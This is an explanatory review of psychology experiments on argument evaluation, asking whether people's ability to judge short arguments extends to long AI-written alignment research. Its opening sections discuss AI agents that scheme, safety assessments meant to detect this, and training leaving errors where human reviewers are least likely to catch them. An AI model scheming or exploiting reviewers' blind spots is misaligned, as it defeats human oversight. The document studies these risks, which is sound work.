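# Whether people's skill at judging arguments carries over from short puzzles to long expert arguments

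## What the evaluation advantage is and why alignment plans depend on it

The evaluation advantage is the claim that people are better at judging arguments than at producing them. Psychologists have gathered evidence for several versions of it, mostly using problems a few lines long. The claim now matters outside psychology because AI developers plan to hand much of their safety research to AI systems and have human experts judge the results.

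Suppose someone argues that every safe AI model passes a certain test, that this model passes the test, and that this model is therefore safe. A reader who pauses over the argument can see that the conclusion doesn't follow, because an unsafe model might pass the test too. Now suppose the same reader is given an 80-page argument, written mostly by an AI system, that a new training method produces safe models. It draws on dozens of experiments and uses terms that did not exist a year ago. It could contain the same mistake, split between page 12 and an appendix. Would the reader still notice it?

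### The argumentative theory of reasoning

The best-known explanation of why people should judge arguments well is the argumentative theory of reasoning, which the cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber set out in *Why do humans reason?* (2011). They propose that reasoning evolved mainly for exchanging arguments with other people, whereas the traditional view is that it exists to improve the reasoner's own beliefs and decisions.

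In Mercier and Sperber's account, other people are a rich source of information, but some of them are mistaken or dishonest. So listeners check how competent and well-meaning a speaker seems, and whether the message fits with what they already believe. Mercier and Sperber call this epistemic vigilance. It leads listeners to reject falsehoods, but also true and useful messages from speakers they do not quite trust. A speaker can overcome this distrust with an argument that starts from premises the listener already accepts and shows that rejecting the conclusion would be inconsistent with them.

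The theory predicts that speaker and listener will reason differently because they want different things from this exchange. A speaker trying to convince someone has little use for arguments against their own position, so people should mostly find arguments for their own side (the confirmation bias, or "myside" bias). They should also be lazy, and not prepare for every possible reply in advance. Mercier illustrates this in *The Argumentative Theory* (2016) with a couple choosing between two apartments. Martin argues for the one in Brooklyn because his commute would be shorter. Sarah could reply that her commute would be longer, take her through unsavoury parts of the city, or fall in rush hour. Martin could prepare for all of these replies, but it takes less effort to wait and see which one she makes.

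A listener gains nothing from being lazy in this way, because accepting a bad argument or rejecting a good one leaves them worse off. Mercier therefore expects people to be "biased and lazy" when they produce arguments and "objective and demanding" when they judge those of others.

However, Mercier expects reasoning to work best when people talk back and forth, disagree, and share some interest in getting the answer right. A newspaper reader, for example, cannot put objections to the journalist, so the objections go unanswered and may leave the reader surer of the original opinion. Mercier thinks that people in such cases still evaluate the argument objectively, and that their unanswered counterarguments strengthen their original opinion afterwards. But he leaves open whether prior beliefs or trust in the source bias the evaluation itself. So the theory gives no strong reason to expect people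 to judge arguments best when they read a long document alone.

The philosopher Sinan Dogramaci (2020) criticizes the evolutionary part of the theory in *What is the Function of Reasoning?* He accepts that the myside bias is among the most widely documented findings in cognitive psychology, but denies that Mercier and Sperber have explained it. Speakers might well benefit from controlling what listeners believe, he argues, but the myside bias only helps them spread what they already believe, whether or not it is true and whether or not spreading it benefits them.

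Dogramaci works through the possible cases. If both parties have the same evidence, the speaker is as likely as the listener to have misread it. If the speaker knows that he has extra evidence, he can show it. If he has extra evidence without knowing it, a habit of pushing his own view would help him no more than it helps people with worse evidence. Mercier, commenting on a draft, suggested that each side does best to assume at first that it is right and let listeners judge objectively what is true. Dogramaci sees no reason why starting out stubborn should uncover the truth faster than starting out ready to yield.

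Mercier and Sperber also defend bias on the grounds that it divides the labour. In their 2017 book *The Enigma of Reason*, two engineers have to choose a design for a bridge. One collects arguments for a suspension bridge, the other collects arguments for a cantilever bridge, and then they debate. Each has to find only half of the arguments. In the passage as Dogramaci quotes it, this saves work only to the extent that judging an argument is easier than finding it. The example assumes that judging is easier, but alignment researchers most want to know whether that is true.

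Dogramaci's objection doesn't affect the experimental findings, because if people are stricter with strangers' arguments than with their own, that is true whether or not evolution explains it. But the objection does weaken the inference from those findings to new settings. A well-supported evolutionary explanation would be a reason to expect the same asymmetry wherever people argue. Without one, expecting it in a new setting requires evidence about that setting.

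### Three claims under one name

The claim that people judge arguments better than they produce them can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The *self-other gap* is people's tendency to judge an argument more strictly when it seems to be someone else's than when it is their own. In the choice-blindness experiments, researchers test whether this gap exists by passing off participants' own arguments as another person's.

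*Discrimination* means accepting sound arguments more often than unsound ones. It is easy to confuse with strictness, which means accepting fewer arguments overall. Suppose a woman accepts 90% of her own sound arguments and 70% of her own unsound ones, but 70% of strangers' sound arguments and 50% of their unsound ones. She has a clear self-other gap, since her acceptance rate is 20 points lower for strangers' arguments. But she accepts sound arguments 20 points more often than unsound ones in both cases, so she is stricter with strangers' arguments without being better at telling which are sound.

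The *cost gap* is the claim that checking an argument takes less skill, time or effort than producing it. Sudoku is a familiar example, because anyone can check a filled-in grid in a minute or two, including people who could not have solved it. Discrimination does not guarantee a cost gap. A mathematician who can tell a good proof from a bad one only by working out the whole proof again discriminates very well but saves no time.

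Laboratory studies of argument evaluation have mostly tested the self-other gap and discrimination. Plans to automate alignment research depend on discrimination and the cost gap.

### What automated alignment research asks of its judges

Alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims their developers intend. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led this work at OpenAI, gave "Evaluation is easier than generation" as one of five reasons for optimism. He called it a very general principle, said it also holds for alignment research, and made it central to the case for automating that research. He repeated the point in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and concluded that AI could take over some or all of the research. Whether checking really is easier than producing is disputed in both computer science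 and alignment.

AI companies have since begun to act on this idea. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, a forum post defending the approach, calls automated safety research the main plan of many AI companies. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic asks whether its language models can speed up alignment research the way they already speed up the development of their successors.

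The most detailed recent outline comes from critics at the UK's AI Security Institute. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of AI agents, each more capable than the last. Copies of the current agent work with human researchers to align the next one, and together they produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys the new agent, which then helps assess its own successor. Early on, people assemble these assessments from evidence that AI systems and humans have produced. Later the agents do more of the assembling, and the human role comes to resemble that of a funding body reading the results of a grant.

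Those readers need to be able to tell sound arguments from unsound ones, because accepting one unsound assessment could put a dangerous system into use. They also need checking an argument to take less effort than writing one, because the agents can write far more, far faster, than people can. The self-other gap, people's tendency to judge others' arguments more critically than their own, helps these readers much less. A panel that distrusts everything an AI system writes will reject good research along with the bad. A team that has spent months steering the agents may come to think of the resulting argument as its own, and the gap would then make the team more lenient.

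The forum post also says that Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth, two long-standing writers on alignment, worry that developers turn to AI for alignment research because they do not know how to do it themselves. If so, the judges have to recognise good research that they could not have produced, which is the most demanding case for the idea that judging work takes less effort than producing it.

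How demanding evaluation is depends on the kind of research. Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if experts reliably agree on what counts as success, as in proving a theorem, and fuzzy if they don't, as in deciding what a paper implies. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, people can tell whether a picture contains a bus without being able to say how. On other fuzzy tasks, human judgment is systematically flawed, and Bowkis and colleagues count weighing evidence for a safety assessment among these.

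A related term, "conceptual alignment research", comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose proposals partly inspired their outline. It means alignment research that experiments and formal methods can do little to check, such as accounts of how an AI system might come to cause harm and overall strategies for preventing it. People can assess these only by thinking and arguing about them.

### How the laboratory case differs from the target case

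External validity is the extent to which a result found in one setting holds for other people, materials and conditions. A psychologist's result about short puzzles may be correct and still have little external validity for safety arguments, which differ from the puzzles in at least eight ways.

| | Typical laboratory problem | Argument that an AI system is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Length | A few lines | Tens of pages, plus the studies it cites |
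| Premises | Two or three | Dozens, many of them dependent on one another |
| Novelty | Everyday words and familiar situations | New concepts, some of them introduced by AI systems |
| Expertise needed | Ordinary schooling | Years in a specialty, sometimes several |
| Hidden premises | Few and easy to supply | Many, possibly common to all the evidence |
| Ground truth | An answer key | Usually none before deployment |
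| Questioning the author | Impossible on paper, easy in group discussion | Possible, but the author is an AI system |
| Author's training | No special training to persuade | Training that rewards human approval |

Long arguments with many premises are harder to judge even for a reader whose accuracy at each step never drops. Suppose she wrongly objects to one sound step in every hundred, and her mistakes are independent. She will raise a false objection to a sound three-step argument about 3% of the time, and at least one to a sound hundred-step argument 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Her objection to the short argument is therefore good evidence of a flaw, but she would probably object to the long one even if it were sound, so she has to check that objection before she can learn anything from it.

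Checking each step of an argument is not enough when the problem is in a *hidden premise*, an assumption that the argument needs but does not state. The argument about the test at the start of this section needs the premise that no unsafe model passes, and a reader can supply it because the argument is only three lines long. Bowkis and colleagues give a harder case, in which ten papers each present evidence that the next agent is not scheming. The risk looks low if a reader treats the papers as independent, but all ten may assume the same theory of what drives an AI model's behaviour. If that theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten fails, and a reader could check every line without finding a mistake.

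*Ground truth* is an independent way to establish whether a conclusion is right, such as an answer key, an experiment or a formal proof. Many laboratory studies use *demonstrable problems*, whose correct answer people can recognise once it is explained, even if they had it wrong. Researchers who want longer and more realistic material can create a partial answer key by adding *planted errors*, which are flaws put into a text on purpose. A reader's *detection rate* is the share of the flaws in a text that the reader finds.

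A real safety argument has no answer key. Baig, Joren and Benton point out in *TASTE* (2026) that misalignment research often forecasts the risks of future systems, with no ground truth to check the forecasts against, so evaluation often falls back on subjective human judgment. Developers also can't test a powerful system by putting it in a position to do serious harm. They measure stand-ins instead, such as performance on honesty tests, and then someone has to judge how far the results bear on whether the system would do such harm.

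Other sciences can tolerate fallible judges because later results correct their mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, and gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment researchers can rely on the same process, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead developers to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error.

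Long arguments from an AI might suit people's judgment better than printed puzzles in one respect. An AI author can keep answering questions, which is closer to the conversations that Mercier and Sperber had in mind. But Mercier makes shared incentives a condition for useful dialogue, and it is not obvious that an AI author meets it. Developers train AI systems partly on human approval, and when work is hard to judge, people can approve of answers that are wrong. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the errors left after such training will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

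They also expect some of these errors to be strange. For instance, an AI agent might save a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, and a human reviewer might not think to look for it.

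## Experiments with short reasoning problems

If people are stricter with strangers' arguments than with their own, they should reject some of their own arguments when they think a stranger wrote them. Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Mercier (2016) tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* by passing off people's own arguments as someone else's. Their two experiments are the most direct test of this difference in strictness, and they also allow a rough estimate of how well people tell good arguments from bad ones.

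### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

For the first experiment, the team recruited 237 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants earned $0.70 for about ten minutes of work. They first solved five syllogisms, each with one premise unstated.

Suppose, for example, that a bookshop sells novels among other books, and that none of its novels are second-hand. What follows about the books in the shop? Some of them are not second-hand, given the unstated premise that novels are books. The conclusion that none of the books are second-hand is tempting but wrong, because the shop might have second-hand cookbooks. Participants chose one of five answers to each problem and wrote down their reasons.

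In the next phase, participants saw all five problems again, each with an answer and explanation supposedly from another participant. They also saw a reminder of their own answer, which they could change. On four of the problems, the reminder was accurate, and the researchers had written the opposing argument to sound plausible.

On the remaining problem, the researchers swapped the two answers. Someone who had wrongly concluded that none of the books were second-hand saw the correct answer presented as her own, and saw her original answer, with the explanation she had typed a few minutes earlier, presented as a stranger's. Someone who had answered correctly saw the most common wrong answer presented as his own, and his correct argument presented as a stranger's.

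Afterwards, 108 participants whose responses the team could classify said they had not noticed the swap. They rejected their own arguments 56% of the time and so kept the answer they had supposedly given. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers (42 of 64), but also 41% of their arguments for right answers (18 of 44).

Participants had seen each problem twice by then, so they might have improved just from the second look. The second experiment, with 174 new participants, tested this by adding a stage at the beginning in which people gave a fast, intuitive answer. They then wrote an argument for that answer and could change the answer before the swap. If a second look was enough to improve people's answers, the answers should have improved while people were writing their arguments.

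Among the 86 participants in the main analysis, the share who answered the swapped problem correctly fell from 53% to 43% while they wrote their arguments, then rose to 64% when they judged those arguments presented as a stranger's. Practice is therefore an unlikely explanation for the rise, although the judging stage did give participants a third look at the problem.

The self-other gap was large among the same participants. While writing their arguments, they changed only 22% of their answers, and they were about as likely to abandon a right answer (24%) as a wrong one (20%). The paper's discussion section gives lower figures, 13% and 5%, but by those figures too, participants were no more likely to abandon wrong answers than right ones. When they thought their own arguments were a stranger's, they rejected 58% of them, including 69% of those for wrong answers and 43% of those for right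 answers.

### How well participants told good arguments from bad

People who reject more bad arguments than good ones can tell the two apart to some extent, but the percentages alone do not show how well. Psychologists often measure this ability, known as discrimination, with *d-prime*, a statistic that separates it from how readily people reject arguments in general.

In the model behind d-prime, each argument gives a reader some impression of how bad it is, and the reader rejects it if that impression passes a threshold. The impressions from good arguments and those from bad arguments form two overlapping bell curves. D-prime is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations. A stricter reader has a lower threshold and rejects more good and bad arguments alike, but the distance between the curves stays the same. If the reader cannot tell good arguments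 from bad ones at all, d-prime is zero.

The formula is

d′ = z(share of bad arguments rejected) − z(share of good arguments rejected),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. For the first experiment this gives z(0.66) − z(0.41), or about 0.63. For the second it gives about 0.68.

A d-prime of 0.65 is modest. Given one good argument and one bad one, a reader with that score would correctly pick out the bad one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If half of all arguments were bad, more than a third of the arguments these participants accepted would be bad. The estimate is also uncertain, since it comes from only 194 people. Pooling the two experiments gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 1.0.

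The true figure could also be somewhat higher because Trouche and colleagues classified arguments by whether the answer was right. If someone got the right answer but explained it badly, and later rejected that explanation, the rejection counted as a mistake. Some of those rejections may have been good judgment.

### Problems with the design

About half of the participants (53% in the first experiment and 46% in the second) said at the end that they had noticed the swap, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. Participants who had answered correctly were more likely to say they had noticed. In the first experiment, 64% of them said so, compared with 41% of those who had answered incorrectly. In the second, the figures were 61% and 30%.

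The main results therefore describe the weaker half of the sample. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a Discover magazine blog post about the study, Neuroskeptic (2015) suggested that some of the remaining participants were not paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers. If so, more careful readers might discriminate better, with a d-prime above 0.65. They might also show a smaller self-other gap, because they would already have checked their own arguments.

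The split between those who noticed and those who didn't is unreliable. Participants read a description of the trick before saying whether they had noticed it, which may have prompted some to say yes. Among those who claimed to have noticed, only 32% in the first experiment and 40% in the second could say which problem the researchers had altered, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five problems.

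People may instead have noticed the swap and denied it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) found in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* that people often keep quiet about such tricks. They asked 41 people to choose the more beautiful of two photographs and, on eight trials, presented the rejected photograph as the chosen one. Participants mentioned 56% of the switches, and afterwards they correctly identified 83% of the switches they had not mentioned. Their pupils had also widened on those trials, a common sign of surprise. Most of those who never spoke up said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment.

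This is a problem for studies that rely on participants to speak up unprompted, but it matters less here because Trouche and colleagues asked everyone directly at the end. When Grassi and colleagues did the same, all 41 participants said they had noticed. Trouche and colleagues also worried that people might deny noticing for fear of losing their pay, so in the second experiment they told half the participants they would be paid whatever they answered. This made little difference (48% of them said they had noticed, against 44% of the others).

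A more serious problem is that the participants believed they had already given a different answer. They might have rejected the argument because they were attached to that answer, without finding anything wrong with the argument.

The same four researchers later showed that this attachment exists even when there are no arguments to judge. In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) asked 99 people to estimate life expectancy in eight countries, then revise their estimates after seeing someone else's. For one country, the researchers presented the participant's own estimate as the other person's and an arbitrary number as the participant's. Participants who missed the swap moved on average only 39% of the way from the arbitrary number towards their real estimate. Giving both numbers equal weight would have moved them 50% of the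 way. In three further experiments with a slightly different swap, participants who missed it moved between 22% and 29% of the way.

Some of the strictness in the 2016 experiments therefore probably came from attachment to an answer, but the experiments cannot show how much. Attachment alone would not explain why people rejected more bad arguments than good ones, but comparing the answers might. On the swapped problem, one of the two answers on the screen was always right and the other was always wrong, so participants could have done better than chance while ignoring the argument. Researchers could test this with a control group that sees both answers without any argument.

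Someone reviewing a long argument usually isn't shown a rival conclusion beside it or told that they hold the opposite view. The 2016 experiments are good evidence that people will reject arguments they recently gave, but weaker evidence that they do so because they read strangers' arguments more carefully than their own.

### Recognising a solution one could not find

*Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) uses a different design that avoids the swap. People answered a problem and then saw a single written argument against their answer.

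In one well-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. The researchers gave this problem and two similar ones to 42 students in Paris, then showed them arguments from people who had tried the problems earlier. Students with a wrong answer switched in 18 of 40 cases (45%) after seeing an argument for the right one. Students with the right answer switched in none of the 35 cases where they saw an argument for a wrong one.

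The team then gave a harder problem to 215 people online. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? Yes, whether or not Linda has a husband. A married Linda would be looking at the unmarried Patrick, and an unmarried Linda would have the married Paul looking at her. Most people answer that it is impossible to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

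Only 19 people got this problem right for the right reason, while 166 gave the usual wrong answer. After reading a correct argument, 65 of the 166 (39%) changed their minds, and 62 of those 65 could then explain the solution themselves. This is direct evidence that recognising the solution took less skill than finding it, since these people had failed to find it on their own.

Most people who got the problem wrong didn't accept a correct argument, even though it was only a sentence or two long. Nobody switched from the right answer to the wrong one, but this is weak evidence that people judge arguments well. Those who had already solved the problem could reject an argument for the wrong answer because they knew its conclusion was false.

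A follow-up test gives better evidence on whether people can tell good arguments from bad ones. The researchers changed the question to whether a married person was looking at someone who was *also* married. This is impossible to tell, so the argument that had been correct before no longer works. Participants read the same arguments, one for each answer. Only 1 of the 26 people (4%) who had correctly answered that it was impossible to tell changed her mind. On the original question, where that answer was wrong, 21 of the 50 people (42%) who had given it changed their minds.

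Both groups started with the same answer and read the same words, so they must have responded to whether the argument fitted the problem. Counting those who switched as having accepted the argument gives a d-prime of about 1.6, far higher than in the experiments with swapped answers. However, the comparison involves only 76 people. The flaw was also not subtle, because the argument answered a different question from the one on the page and the researchers had not disguised this.

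### Groups and the Wason selection task

People do much better when they can discuss a problem. The best-known demonstration uses a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. Participants are asked which cards they need to turn over to find out whether this rule is true of all four: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

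The correct cards to turn over are the E and the 7. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7, which people tend to miss. The K is unnecessary because the rule doesn't cover consonants. Many people choose the 4, but neither a vowel nor a consonant behind it would break the rule.

In experiments by Moshman and Geil (1998), about 9% of people working alone solved the task, compared with 70% to 80% of those who discussed it in small groups. Other researchers repeated this comparison and found smaller but still large gains. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) found that 9% of individuals and 50% of groups were correct. Mercier and co-authors (2016) found that 20% of individuals and 63% of groups were correct.

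Trouche, Sander and Mercier found a similar improvement on the problem about Paul, Linda and Patrick. They asked 98 students in Switzerland to solve it alone and then in groups of three to five. In the 22 groups they analysed, 22% of students were right before the discussion and 63% afterwards. In all 11 groups where at least one member had found the answer, that member convinced the others, including five groups where everyone else agreed on the same wrong answer. Psychologists call this "truth wins". Boku and colleagues (2018) got similar results on this kind of problem in Japan.

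The researchers excluded one group that did not adopt the correct answer even though a member had found it. The group decided that "married" and "not married" might not cover everyone, because it wasn't clear where a widower or someone in a civil union belonged. The researchers considered this defensible, since the group had found a hidden premise in the three-sentence problem that the answer key didn't account for.

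Group results depend on more than how well people judge arguments. If 9% of people can solve the Wason task alone, even a group of six has only a 43% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.91⁶). The groups in Moshman and Geil's study solved it far more often than that. Many of them must have worked out the solution together, so their success is partly evidence that people *produce* better arguments in conversation.

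Group members might accept the right answer because of the argument for it or because the person giving it sounds sure. Confidence does matter in some settings. Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) had pairs solve easy mathematical problems, and in 12 pairs the more confident partner was wrong. Seven of these pairs adopted the wrong answer. But in the Swiss study, groups adopted the right answer even in the four cases where the most confident member was not one of those who had it. Many students could also solve new problems of the same kind afterwards, which they could not have done by just deferring to a confident speaker.

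Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, also found that arguments help the right answer to a counterintuitive problem spread. It spread through large groups when people could discuss the problem, but little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

People can also make such gains without discussion. Maciejovsky and Budescu replaced it with competitive auctions, and participants learned to solve the Wason task about as well. The researchers attributed this to pooled information and feedback from payoffs, both of which a reviewer of a long argument may lack.

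In six studies reported in *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues asked people to estimate how well individuals and groups would do on the Wason task. Most people, even specialists, underestimated how much discussion helps. This is a reason to be wary of experts' intuitions about how well people evaluate arguments, including the intuition that people do it badly.

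### When the truth does not win

Most of the problems in these experiments are demonstrable. Laughlin and Ellis (1986) set out four conditions for demonstrability, and the syllogism about the bookshop meets all of them fairly well.

1. **The group agrees on a system of concepts in which the problem can be solved.** For the syllogism this is elementary logic. The agreement is not perfect, because in everyday speech "some books are not second-hand" suggests that others are, whereas in logic it doesn't.
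2. **There is enough information to solve the problem within that system.** The fact about the novels, together with the premise that novels are books, is all anyone needs.
3. **People who cannot solve the problem know enough to recognise a correct solution.** Anyone who knows what a cookbook is can see that the shop might sell second-hand ones.
4. **People who can solve it have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate the solution to the others.** Mentioning the cookbooks takes a few seconds.

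When a problem fails one of these conditions, the advantage of discussion can shrink or disappear. Trouche, Sander and Mercier found an example when they gave three arithmetic problems to 151 French ten-year-olds. In one, a collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it again for €90. How much has he made? He has spent €140 and received €160, so the answer is €20. A common wrong answer is €10, because he seems to lose €10 when he pays €80 for a stamp he has just sold for €70.

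In groups where at least one child had the right answer, that answer prevailed in only 8 of 13 discussions of the stamp problem, compared with 14 of 15 discussions of the other two problems. The most confident child often prevailed, even when wrong. Johnson and Torcivia (1967) found much the same with pairs of adults. Trouche, Sander and Mercier suggest that those who were right could do the sum but could not explain what was wrong with the tempting answer.

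In other cases the listeners lack the concepts they need. Levin and Druyan (1993) gave children a physics problem that depended on the difference between ordinary speed and speed of rotation, and the children's answers got worse after discussion. Stanovich and West (1999) found that for some probability problems, which experts had long disagreed about, arguments for the standard answer were no more convincing than arguments against it.

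Problems also vary in how demonstrable they are, as Richardson and Keil (2022) point out in *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion*. The scale runs from mathematics, which is the most demonstrable, to matters of taste. In their experiments, even seven-year-olds expected discussion to help with a Sudoku. Adults and older children preferred to ask people separately about the world's favourite fruit, since discussion offers no way to settle who is right. Long arguments about AI safety are much less demonstrable than mathematics.

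Discussion does not always help people solve syllogisms, even though their answers are among the easiest to prove. In *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso (2024) gave eight syllogisms to 239 students in Argentina. About half the students worked alone and half in groups of three to five. They read complete arguments and judged whether each conclusion followed, which is closer to what a reviewer does than finding a conclusion themselves.

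The groups judged an average of 6.07 out of 8 arguments correctly, slightly more than the individuals' 5.70. The whole improvement came from valid arguments, where the groups were 81% accurate, compared with 68% for individuals. On invalid arguments, the groups were less accurate than individuals, at 70% against 74%. They did worst on invalid arguments with believable conclusions, getting about 50% right, compared with 61% for individuals.

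In one of those arguments, the premises are that no actresses are writers and that some actresses are famous women. The conclusion, that some writers are not famous women, is true but doesn't follow. If every writer were a famous woman, and every actress were a famous woman who wasn't a writer, both premises would be true and the conclusion would be false.

Someone has to think of a counterexample before the group can recognise it. This may be why discussion helped with valid arguments but not with invalid ones. A member who sees why a conclusion follows can explain the steps to the others, but when an invalid argument has a true conclusion, members have little reason to look for a counterexample.

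The drop on believable invalid arguments may be partly chance. Massolo and colleagues counted each of the 120 group members separately in their statistical tests, although each group gave a joint answer, which makes the results look more certain than they are. In a second study, 115 students judged the same arguments alone, then in groups, then alone again. Discussion again improved their judgments of valid arguments only.

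## Experiments with short arguments about contested questions

The groups in Argentina did worst on invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Psychologists call this *belief bias*, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable, even if the conclusion doesn't follow. The bias is easy to measure with syllogisms, because people agree on which conclusions are true and the validity of each argument can be checked with logic.

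Researchers have much less to check people's judgments against when the question is political or moral. People disagree about whether abortion should be legal, for example, and nobody can prove an answer that everyone else will accept. Experiments on such questions use arguments nearly as short as the logic puzzles, so they give some idea of how people judge arguments when there is no agreed answer.

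### How much agreement with the conclusion counts

Deans-Browne and Singmann (2025), in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, ran three online experiments on political arguments. Participants first rated eight claims, such as "Abortion should be legal", from extremely false to extremely true. They then read one argument about each claim and rated the argument's quality.

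According to Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, the researchers' good arguments gave statistics or causes that strongly supported the claim. For example, one compared the rate of gun homicides in the United States with the average for 22 other rich countries. The bad arguments restated the claim as if that were a reason for it, or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. Before the first experiment, the researchers had 49 other people compare the arguments side by side to check that the good ones seemed better.

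Participants rated the good arguments higher than the bad ones, but whether they agreed with the conclusion made a bigger difference. According to Hedrih, the effect of agreement in the first experiment was roughly three times the effect of quality. The researchers worried that asking participants for their beliefs first might have led them to think their beliefs should count, so in the second experiment they had half the participants rate the arguments first. The results were the same.

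The ratio between the effects of belief and argument quality depends on which beliefs and arguments researchers compare, so it is not always three to one. In a follow-up study, *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) had 152 Americans rate 75-word arguments on a six-point scale. Each step on the seven-point belief scale changed the rating by about 0.33 points, so people at opposite ends of the scale differed by 1.95 points. Good arguments scored 1.45 points higher than appeals to authority and 0.79 points higher than arguments that undercut themselves. The effect of belief was therefore 1.3 times the effect of quality in the first comparison and 2.5 times in the second.

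Both figures compare the most extreme believers with the most extreme disbelievers. Two people on opposite sides of the middle, each one step from it, would differ by about 0.65 points, less than either difference in quality. The conclusion in the three-experiment paper's abstract, that belief plays "at least as large a role" as quality, is also more cautious than the paper's title.

FORRT's *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role on perceived argument* lists only one replication, the 2024 study by the same research group. However, Deans-Browne and colleagues point out that Stanovich and West found a similar pattern in 1997 with one-sentence arguments. In that study, people's beliefs predicted their ratings better than the arguments' actual strength, which eight philosophy experts confirmed.

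### The same sentences with opposite conclusions

People might rate arguments for their own side higher because those arguments are better, or because they know more about the evidence behind them. To check the first possibility in the third experiment, the researchers wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning argument for each topic using nearly the same sentences, changing only the order and the conclusion.

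In a made-up example, one version lists four effects of a new road: it would take lorries out of the town centre, destroy a wood, bring more noise to the villages, and shorten the drive to the hospital. It concludes that the council should build the road. The other version starts with the wood, puts the lorries and the hospital in the middle, ends with the noise, and concludes that the council should not build it. Neither version explains why the reasons on one side outweigh those on the other.

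Left-leaning and right-leaning participants each gave higher ratings to the version that matched their politics. The two versions presented almost identical evidence, so the evidence cannot explain the difference in ratings.

Participants also rated these arguments higher than appeals to authority, which surprised Deans-Browne and colleagues. They suspect that readers overlooked the conflict because each sentence was strong evidence by itself. Some readers may instead have taken the opposing sentences as a fair admission of the costs. If readers did overlook the conflict, they did so in a 75-word text where the conflicting sentences were next to each other.

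Relying on prior beliefs can be reasonable. If a bookseller's accounts show that she sold more books than she ever stocked, she is right to suspect the accounts before she finds the error. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments*, cite a model based on probability theory in which prior beliefs *should* affect how good an argument seems. Cruz, Hayes and colleagues, in *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?*, likewise object to treating belief and logic as opposites.

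This defence is less useful to someone whose job is to review arguments. A developer asks for a review in case its current view is wrong. If the reviewers share that view and mark arguments partly on whether they support it, their verdict will partly repeat the view they were supposed to check.

### Strictness changed more than discrimination

In both the 2024 study and the one by Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, agreeing with the conclusion raised the ratings of good and bad arguments by about the same amount, so beliefs changed how strict people were but not how well they told good arguments from bad ones. But in an earlier analysis with a different statistical model, *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, Deans-Browne and Singmann (2023) found that people told them apart better when their beliefs were stronger.

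Even if discrimination stays the same, a change in strictness can lead to wrong verdicts. By the 2024 figures, a firm believer would rate a self-undermining argument for her own view about 1.2 points higher than a good argument against it (1.95 − 0.79). She could still rank two arguments for the same conclusion correctly, but a reviewer who has to accept or reject a single argument can't make that comparison.

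### Inconsistency in other people's moral judgments

In the political experiments, the researchers had to decide which arguments counted as good. Consistency is a firmer standard because they can apply it without knowing the right answer. Suppose a man approves of a medical programme when he hears that it will save 200 of 600 patients, but disapproves when he hears that 400 of the 600 will die. Both descriptions give the same outcome, so his answers are inconsistent whether or not the programme is a good idea.

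In *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?*, Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025) used this standard to test the self-other gap in two experiments, with 814 and 1,623 people representative of the UK population. In both, people were more likely to recognise inconsistency in others' moral judgments than in their own. Trouche and colleagues had found such a gap with logic problems, and these experiments extend the finding to questions on which people disagree.

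The second experiment tested three possible explanations:

- **Motivated reasoning.** People may not want to find fault with themselves. Having to account for one's judgments supposedly reduces this, but when the researchers varied how accountable people were, it made no difference. People could still be protecting themselves without realising it.
- **Effort.** People did spend longer reviewing others' judgments than their own, but the extra time explained only a fraction of the gap.
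- **Limited insight.** People may see inconsistency in others because they don't know the others' reasons. If so, they should have been less confident when judging others, and the researchers found no support for this.

The gap is well established but mostly unexplained. It is not enough to show good discrimination, because people may also wrongly accuse others of inconsistency more often.

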